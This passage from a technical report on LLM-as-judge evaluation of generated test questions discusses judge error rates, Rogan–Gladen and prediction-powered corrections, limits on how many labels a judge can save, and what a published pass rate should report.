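Šindelář and Bojar suggest that picking the best of three sets is easier for a model than choosing a number between 0 and 100. They also suggest that rating an answer takes more inference, because it requires understanding the question and the answer as well as the text. They have not tested either explanation. They also did not try scrambled questions on the models that ranked the question sets, so those models may be easy to fool too.

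An answer-based metric avoids some of these problems by comparing the judge's answer with a reference answer, but the reference may be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that graders who rely only on reference answers give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out. Averaging several graders doesn't help, because they all make the same mistake.

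### Whether direct grading escapes the competence limit

To decide whether 40 is the right answer to the question about Duquesne, a direct grader has to find out from the passage how many men Duquesne sent, just as an answering judge does. Its scores for correctness therefore depend on how well it can answer questions, even though it doesn't have to produce an answer. Its scores for fluency probably depend less on that ability.

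The *ErrEval* results fit this. The four graders' correlations range from 0.27 to 0.42 for fluency and from 0.12 to 0.51 for answer consistency, which requires the grader to understand the passage. The gap between LLaMA-3 and GPT-4o is 0.07 for fluency and 0.39 for answer consistency.

The earlier test of PMAN by Wang and colleagues also allows a comparison. The table gives s − f, the gap between the shares of sound and broken questions that each model passed:

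| Model | Yes/no questions, answering first | Yes/no questions, judging directly | Other questions, answering first | Other questions, judging directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 | – | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

Answering the question before judging it made little difference for GPT-4 and helped GPT-3.5 a great deal, but Llama 2 did better when it judged directly. Each test had only 50 questions of each kind, so small differences mean little. Still, judging directly clearly didn't improve GPT-3.5's results.

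A grader has one advantage in that it can start from the reference answer and look for the sentence that supports it. This can be easier than finding the answer without it, but it also makes the grader more likely to accept a wrong answer, as the models in Krumdick and colleagues' study usually did.

Grading also requires judging how serious a fault is, which answering doesn't. In two examples from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a model grading a student's mathematics solution identified the main error and still gave too many points. The solutions often looked plausible or ended in the right result, and the models gave such solutions more credit than the experts did. A more capable grader could therefore find more faults in generated questions and still score them too high.

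### Trained judges and newer models

Developers often train a small model as a judge because it is cheaper to run than a leading model. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such judges judge the output of newer models. Each judge was given a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, both from the same model, and had to pick the correct one.

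The researchers divided the models that wrote the answers into two groups. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the weaker, mostly older models were right 17% to 26% of the time and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. They then trained three models as judges, using three training methods, which gave nine judges for each group of answers. For a judge trained on the weaker models' answers, they calculated

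future-proofing = accuracy on the stronger models' answers − accuracy on the weaker models' answers

All nine values were negative, from −0.9 to −6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on those answers than judges trained on the weaker models' answers. They also remained usable on the weaker models' answers, where their accuracy ranged from 3.3 points lower to 2.1 points higher than that of judges trained on those answers.

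Training an old judge further can sometimes replace training a new one from scratch. The researchers tested this with one of the training methods, training the old judges further on the stronger models' answers. The loss in moving from weak to strong answers shrank from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

Unfamiliar questions reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar answers did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were 2.1 to 10.2 points less accurate on questions that were not in their training data. This is a concern for scoring generated questions, which are nearly always new to the judge.

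These judges compared answers, so the losses may differ in size for models that rate questions. But the same risk applies to any trained part of a metric. RQUGE's scorer was trained on human ratings of candidate answers, and *ErrEval*'s detector was trained on questions by GPT-4o and older generators. A current generator may make subtler mistakes than those in either training set.

### Recent models and domain experts

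Most of the graders discussed so far are at least a generation old. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of reasoning in chemistry, experts and GPT-5.2 rated the same 600 questions on four qualities. Their agreement averaged 0.919 on AC2, a measure that stays high when nearly all ratings are similar. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts about as well as GPT-5.2 did, or better.

That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the models would have caught a question that the experts would have rejected. The experts' average score was 4.53, and every question in the sample reached the pass mark of 4.0.

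Experts and models disagreed much more about research questions. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports that models gave high novelty scores to research questions written by other models. Experts reviewing 50 samples preferred the questions drawn from human authors' work, and often described the model-written ones as small changes to ideas in the background papers. But an automatic comparison of meaning found that the human authors' questions were closer to those papers, so the experts may have been reacting to something other than similarity. A question-answering model would not help here, because a research question has no answer in an existing text.

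Recent models can also disagree with one another about ordinary test questions. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) generated 9,074 questions for school English lessons, and a commercial grading model passed 97.8% of them. The researchers had three models from other companies grade a sample of 390 questions without showing them the first model's verdicts. Cohen's kappa between their verdicts and the first model's was about 0.13, and the three models agreed no better with one another.

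The graders usually give the same verdict despite the low kappa, because they pass nearly every question. Two graders that each reject a random 2.2% of questions would agree on 95.7% of all questions, so agreement on 96.3% gives a kappa of only 0.13. But the graders reject different questions. Which questions a developer filters out would therefore depend on the grader.

All the graders scored fill-in-the-blank questions lower than multiple-choice ones. As in the ELOQUENT contest, the models were better at ranking groups of questions than at giving scores that other models would reproduce. Chen and colleagues had no ratings from people or results from students, so it is unclear which grader was most accurate.

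They also trained an open model on more than 40,000 of the commercial grader's verdicts. Across different versions of the training, the share of rejected questions that the model caught rose from 8% to 63%, but its F1 never exceeded 0.25 because it also wrongly rejected more good questions. The model had learned the format of the verdicts but not how to separate good questions from bad ones.

### Costs and typical errors

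The choice between the methods depends on what a developer can afford and which faults matter most:

| | Answering | Direct grading | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low: one short answer and a comparison, often with a small model | Moderate: often a separate request for each quality, with written reasoning | High: several trained raters for every question |
| Reference answer | Needed | Needed only for answer consistency | Needed only for answer consistency |
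| Explanation | The judge's answer, which can reveal a mismatch | A written reason, which may be wrong | A reason, if the rater records one |
| Typical errors | Fails hard but sound questions, passes guessable ones and ignores poor wording | Gives flawed questions high marks and applies an uncertain standard | Raters disagree at first, overlook faults and apply criteria differently |

Human review takes a lot of work. For *QGEval*, three people each rated 3,000 questions on seven qualities, giving 63,000 scores before they reviewed any disagreements.

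Large testing programmes also try out questions on students. In *Automated item evaluation*, Maeda and Lu (2026) studied 52,759 English and mathematics questions from Smarter Balanced, which runs school tests in several US states. Students had tried out 86% of them, and the programme had permanently rejected 34%. But among the rejected questions that the researchers set aside for testing, only 19% had a usable reason for the rejection on record.

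Maeda and Lu trained a model to predict these rejections from the wording of a question and a two-sentence critique by a small language model. The area under the ROC curve was 0.80, and it was higher for mathematics (0.86) than for English (0.72). The model was not given the reading passages, images or correct answers, so it could not check answer consistency. Its predictions were more like an experienced reviewer's sense of which questions tend to cause trouble.

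Such a model could serve as a first filter when questions are easy to generate. At its stricter setting, it flagged 91% of the rejected mathematics questions but also 44% of the acceptable ones. If 390 of 1,000 new questions were unusable, it would remove about 355 of them and 268 acceptable ones. Of the 377 left, about 9% would be unusable, down from 39%.

The model had the most difficulty with questions that reviewers had rejected for bias, insensitivity or poor accessibility, especially in English. A judge that scores questions by answering them would miss these too, because a question can be unfair to some students and still have a clear answer in the text.

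## Checking the judge, correcting the score and reporting it

The pass rate depends on three unknowns: g, the share of questions that are sound; s, the share of sound questions that the judge passes; and f, the share of broken questions that it passes. If people label enough questions to measure s and f, a developer can calculate g from the pass rate.

### Measuring the judge's errors

1. Draw questions at random from every generator under test, before looking at the judge's results.
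2. Have at least two people label each question as sound or broken. They read the same text as the judge and answer the question themselves before they see the reference answer, then settle their disagreements.
3. Run the judge on these questions with the same prompt, text limit and answer comparison as in the real test.
4. Count how many sound questions and how many broken questions passed. The two shares are s and f.
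5. Repeat the count separately for easy and hard questions, for short and long texts, and for each generator.

The labellers should not see the judge's answers, which could lead them to read a vague question as the judge did. Labelling mostly failed questions would find many of the broken ones but leave out those that passed, so the estimate of f would be too low.

A few labelling mistakes can distort f when broken questions are rare. Suppose 20 of 200 questions are broken and the judge passes 2 of them, so f is 10%. If the labellers wrongly mark 5 sound questions as broken, and the judge passes those 5, the measured f is 7 out of 25, or 28%. Checking every "broken" label a second time, whatever the judge's verdict, is therefore worthwhile.

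Estimates from small groups are very rough. If a group has only 10 broken questions and the judge passes 2, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 6% to 51%. A developer with few labels may have to use only two groups, such as easy and hard questions.

### Correcting the pass rate

Solving the formula for g gives

g = (pass rate − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade answers.

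Suppose that a generator of yes/no questions has a pass rate of 80%, with GPT-4 as the judge and the PMAN prompt. Wang and colleagues measured the error rates for this case in two ways, which lead to different results:

| Questions used to measure the error rates | s | f | Corrected share of sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, half of them paired with the wrong passage | 0.92 | 0.10 | (0.80 − 0.10) / 0.82 ≈ 85% |
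| Written by generators and labelled by the researchers | 0.966 | 0.244 | (0.80 − 0.244) / 0.722 ≈ 77% |

One correction raises the score by 5 points and the other lowers it by 3. The second is more credible because mismatched pairs are unusually easy to reject. With so few labels, chance could explain the difference in f for yes/no questions, but not for other questions. There, GPT-4 passed none of the 50 mismatched pairs but 11 of the 52 broken generated questions.

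Even the second pair of rates may not hold for a new generator. Half of the 100 generated yes/no questions came from one older system and only a quarter from GPT-4, so most of the 41 broken ones probably have the faults of older systems. If a new generator makes subtler mistakes, f will be higher and the true share of sound questions will be lower than 77%.

With s at 0.966 and f at 0.244, the raw pass rate is correct only when about 88% of the questions are sound. It is too high for any generator below that level and slightly too low for any above it.

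### How uncertain the result is

The 0.244 comes from 10 passes among 41 broken questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 39%. Even if everything else is exact, the formula gives a g of 80% at the low end of that interval and 71% at the high end.

The other figures are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of error. If P is the pass rate on n questions, and people have labelled B broken and S sound questions, then

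variance of g ≈ [P(1 − P)/n + (1 − g)² × f(1 − f)/B + g² × s(1 − s)/S] / (s − f)²

Suppose the pass rate of 80% came from 1,000 questions. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval for g is then about 70% to 86%. Scoring a million questions would narrow the interval only from 16 points to 15, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels.

Those labels go further if the developer divides them well between sound and broken questions. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and then aiming for this ratio:

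B/S ≈ (1/P − 1) × √(f / (1 − s))

In the example, this gives about two broken questions for every three sound ones, close to the 41 broken and 59 sound questions that Wang and colleagues had. If 77% of a generator's questions are sound, a random sample contains fewer than one broken question for every three sound ones, so the developer would have to label more questions to find enough broken ones.

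Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations with 1,000 graded answers, 200 human labels, an s of 0.9 and an f of 0.3. It contained the true value about 95% of the time. An ordinary interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few values where the raw rate was nearly right.

The correction becomes less reliable as s approaches f, because dividing by s − f multiplies every error in the numerator, by 1.4 when the difference is 0.72 and by 3.3 when it is 0.30. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, two judges from the earlier yes/no test, each have error rates based on 50 sound and 50 broken questions. For a generator whose questions are 80% sound, the margin of error for g is about 8 points with GPT-4 and 33 points with GPT-3.5, even if the pass rate is exact. If s and f are equal, every generator gets the same pass rate, so g cannot be calculated from it.

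A corrected value below 0% or above 100% is a warning. For instance, a pass rate of 20% with f at 0.244 gives −6%. This can happen by chance or because f was measured on the wrong kind of question.

How large s − f must be for a judge to be usable depends on the difference the developer needs to detect and on what the labels could show on their own. If people labelled 100 random questions from the same generator without a judge, the margin would also be about 8 points, so GPT-3.5 is much worse than no judge here and GPT-4 adds almost nothing. Lee and colleagues similarly tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses. For the same number of labels, none of the corrected estimates was more precise than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini did have an advantage on an easier test.

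### Getting more from the same labels

The Rogan–Gladen formula wastes some information. If the labelled questions are a random sample from the generator, the share of sound questions among them is already an estimate of g. A method called prediction-powered inference starts from that share and uses the judge to adjust it:

g = share of labelled questions that are sound + λ × (pass rate on all questions − pass rate on labelled questions)

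Suppose people accept 78 of 100 labelled questions, and the judge passes 82 of the same 100 but only 80% of the full set. The labelled sample was probably a little easier than average, so the estimate is adjusted down from 0.78. The size of the adjustment depends on a weight, λ, which is set by how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. With λ at 0.8, the estimate is 0.78 + 0.8 × (0.80 − 0.82) ≈ 0.76. For a useless judge, λ is close to 0, so the estimate relies on the human labels and doesn't become unstable.

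The drawback of prediction-powered inference is that the labelled questions must have the same mix as the full set being scored. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased when the share of correct answers differs between the two sets, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula stays accurate as long as s and f are the same in both. For scoring questions, it makes sense to use prediction-powered inference with a fresh random sample from each generator, and the Rogan–Gladen formula when the labels are older or deliberately balanced.

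Reusing s and f for a second generator saves labels but is risky, because both rates can differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports an example in which Gemma 4 31B graded two models' answers to a set of biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's s − f was only 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.53 on Qwen's.

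| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +13.7 | +4.2 to +22.4 |

The correction with shared error rates made the result worse and put the wrong model ahead with apparent confidence. Only prediction-powered inference got the direction right, and it exaggerated the lead. Fiedler suggests calculating s − f for each model and checking whether the confidence interval for the difference between the two values includes zero. Passing this check is only a minimum requirement. A set of mathematics questions passed it, but the correction with shared rates still gave one model a clear lead when the two were almost equal.

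Question generators could easily differ in the same way, since harder questions lower s and subtler faults raise f.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a limit on what any such correction can achieve. They consider a model whose answers are right or wrong, a judge that grades them, and a small random sample of answers with correct grades. If the judge is no more accurate than the model, using it can at best halve the number of correct grades that an unbiased method needs, however many answers the judge grades.

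The argument has two parts. The first shows that the judge can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct grades. The quantity 1 − ρ² is the share of the variance in the correct grades that the verdicts leave unexplained. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ reaches this limit when the judge has graded a very large number of answers.

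The second part shows that a judge no better than the model leaves at least half of the variance unexplained. Let b, which is at least one half, be the share of answers that are right. The shorter of the two proofs runs roughly as follows:

1. The correct grades are 1 or 0, so their variance is b(1 − b).
2. Replace each verdict with the probability c that an answer with this verdict is right. This cannot lower the correlation with the correct grades, and it leaves an average variance of c(1 − c) unexplained.
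3. If the judge is wrong at least as often as the model, its error rate is at least 1 − b. As long as the judge is right at least half the time, the unexplained variance is then at least (1 − b)/2.
4. Dividing this by b(1 − b) gives an unexplained share of at least 1/(2b). Since b cannot exceed 1, the share is at least one half.

For a model that is right 90% of the time, the unexplained share is at least 1/1.8, so each label is worth at most 1.8 labels. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

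In practice, the savings were usually smaller. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found a value above 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot responses, the value came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts helped a little.

A judge's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether it will rank models correctly. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but the ranking of ten leading models changed a great deal when its answers replaced the answer key. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its errors at random, kept the ranking almost intact. Llama's errors did more harm because they were not random. When a better model avoids a mistake that weaker models share with the judge, the judge marks its correct answer wrong.

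Dorner and colleagues studied the grading of models, so applying their result to question quality is an inference. The mathematics needs only two yes/no labels for each item, and "sound" and "passes" would serve as well as "right" and "graded as right". The share of sound questions then takes the place of b, and the limit of 2 applies when the judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the generator writes a broken question. The table shows what the formula gives if s stays at 0.966 and f at 0.244:

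| Share of sound questions | Judge agrees with the labellers | Most that each label can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 2.2 |
| 77% | 92% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 96% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 96% | 1.15 |

As the generator improves, the judge agrees with people more often but saves fewer labels. When 99% of the questions are sound, the judge is hardly worth using to save labels, because it wrongly flags far more questions than are actually broken.

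The limit applies only if people label a random sample. The paper's revised theorem states this condition, which the original version did not spell out. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a rule for deciding whether to send each item to the expensive rater, based on the item itself. This helps most when the cheap rater's errors are concentrated in certain kinds of item, which could include a generator's long or multi-step questions. Each question must have a known chance of selection so that the developer can weight the results correctly.

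### Putting limits on the error rates

With few labels, the estimates of s and f can be far off by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (April 2026) tries to reduce this problem by ruling out unlikely values. The method uses the human labels to calculate a range for each error rate that contains the true value with 75% probability, assuming every value was equally likely beforehand. If 10 of 41 broken questions passed, the range for f would be about 18% to 33%. The method then searches for the values of g, s and f that best fit both the labelled and unlabelled items, keeping s and f within their ranges.

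The researchers tested the method on errors in classifying toxic comments and on unsafe chatbot responses. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the best methods that set no such limits. Dividing the items by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. They are still modest, because reducing the mean squared error by 30% makes the typical error only about 16% smaller.

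Restricting each error rate to a range introduces some bias. If the true rate lies outside its range, the estimate moves away from the true value, and grading more items with the judge won't correct it. When faults are rare, as they are with a good question generator, a wrong limit on how often the judge rejects good items causes the largest error, so s needs the most care.

### Reliability statistics that need no labels

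Because labels are expensive, some evaluators use statistics from educational testing that can be computed from the judge's verdicts alone. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) argues that these statistics mostly describe the items being judged. The main example is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the parts of a test separate high scorers from low scorers.

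Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on each of ten checklist points was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and its output was readable for 180 of them. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A judge that made no errors would also score about 0.52 here, so that value is not evidence of a mediocre judge.

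In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at the measured 4.7% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 ranged from 0.01, when the answers were about equally good, to 0.68, when their quality varied widely. This suggests that a similar statistic for generated questions could rise simply because a developer added some very bad questions to the set.

Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was much more informative. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so an evaluator would know which ones to rewrite. Zhu recommends recalculating any reliability coefficient on the correct labels, to show the coefficient a perfect judge would have got on the same items.

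A judge's unreadable output can matter as much as its wrong verdicts. When an answer needed five points to pass, the judge made the right decision in 92.8% of the 180 cases where its output was readable. Counting the 30 unreadable outputs as errors lowered its accuracy to 79.5%.

### What to report

A published pass rate should come with enough detail for a reader to repeat the test and judge how far to trust it:

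- The judge's exact name and version, the full prompt and the temperature, and whether the judge could decline to answer. The report should also give the number of refusals and unreadable replies and explain how they were counted.
- The length of the texts in tokens, the most that the judge could read, and the share of texts that the program cut, split or searched.
- The method for comparing answers. If a language model compared them, its name and instructions belong here too.
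- The same judge's pass rate on comparable human-written questions.
- The judge's closed-book pass rate.
- The values of s and f with confidence intervals and the number of sound and broken questions behind them, for each generator and for the main types of question. The report should describe who labelled the questions and what they could see.
- The raw pass rate next to the corrected one, with the name of the correction. The interval should include the uncertainty from the human labels as well as from the number of questions scored.
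- The ranking of the generators under a second judge, preferably from a different company. If the order changes, the report should give both rankings and not name a winner until people have labelled more questions.
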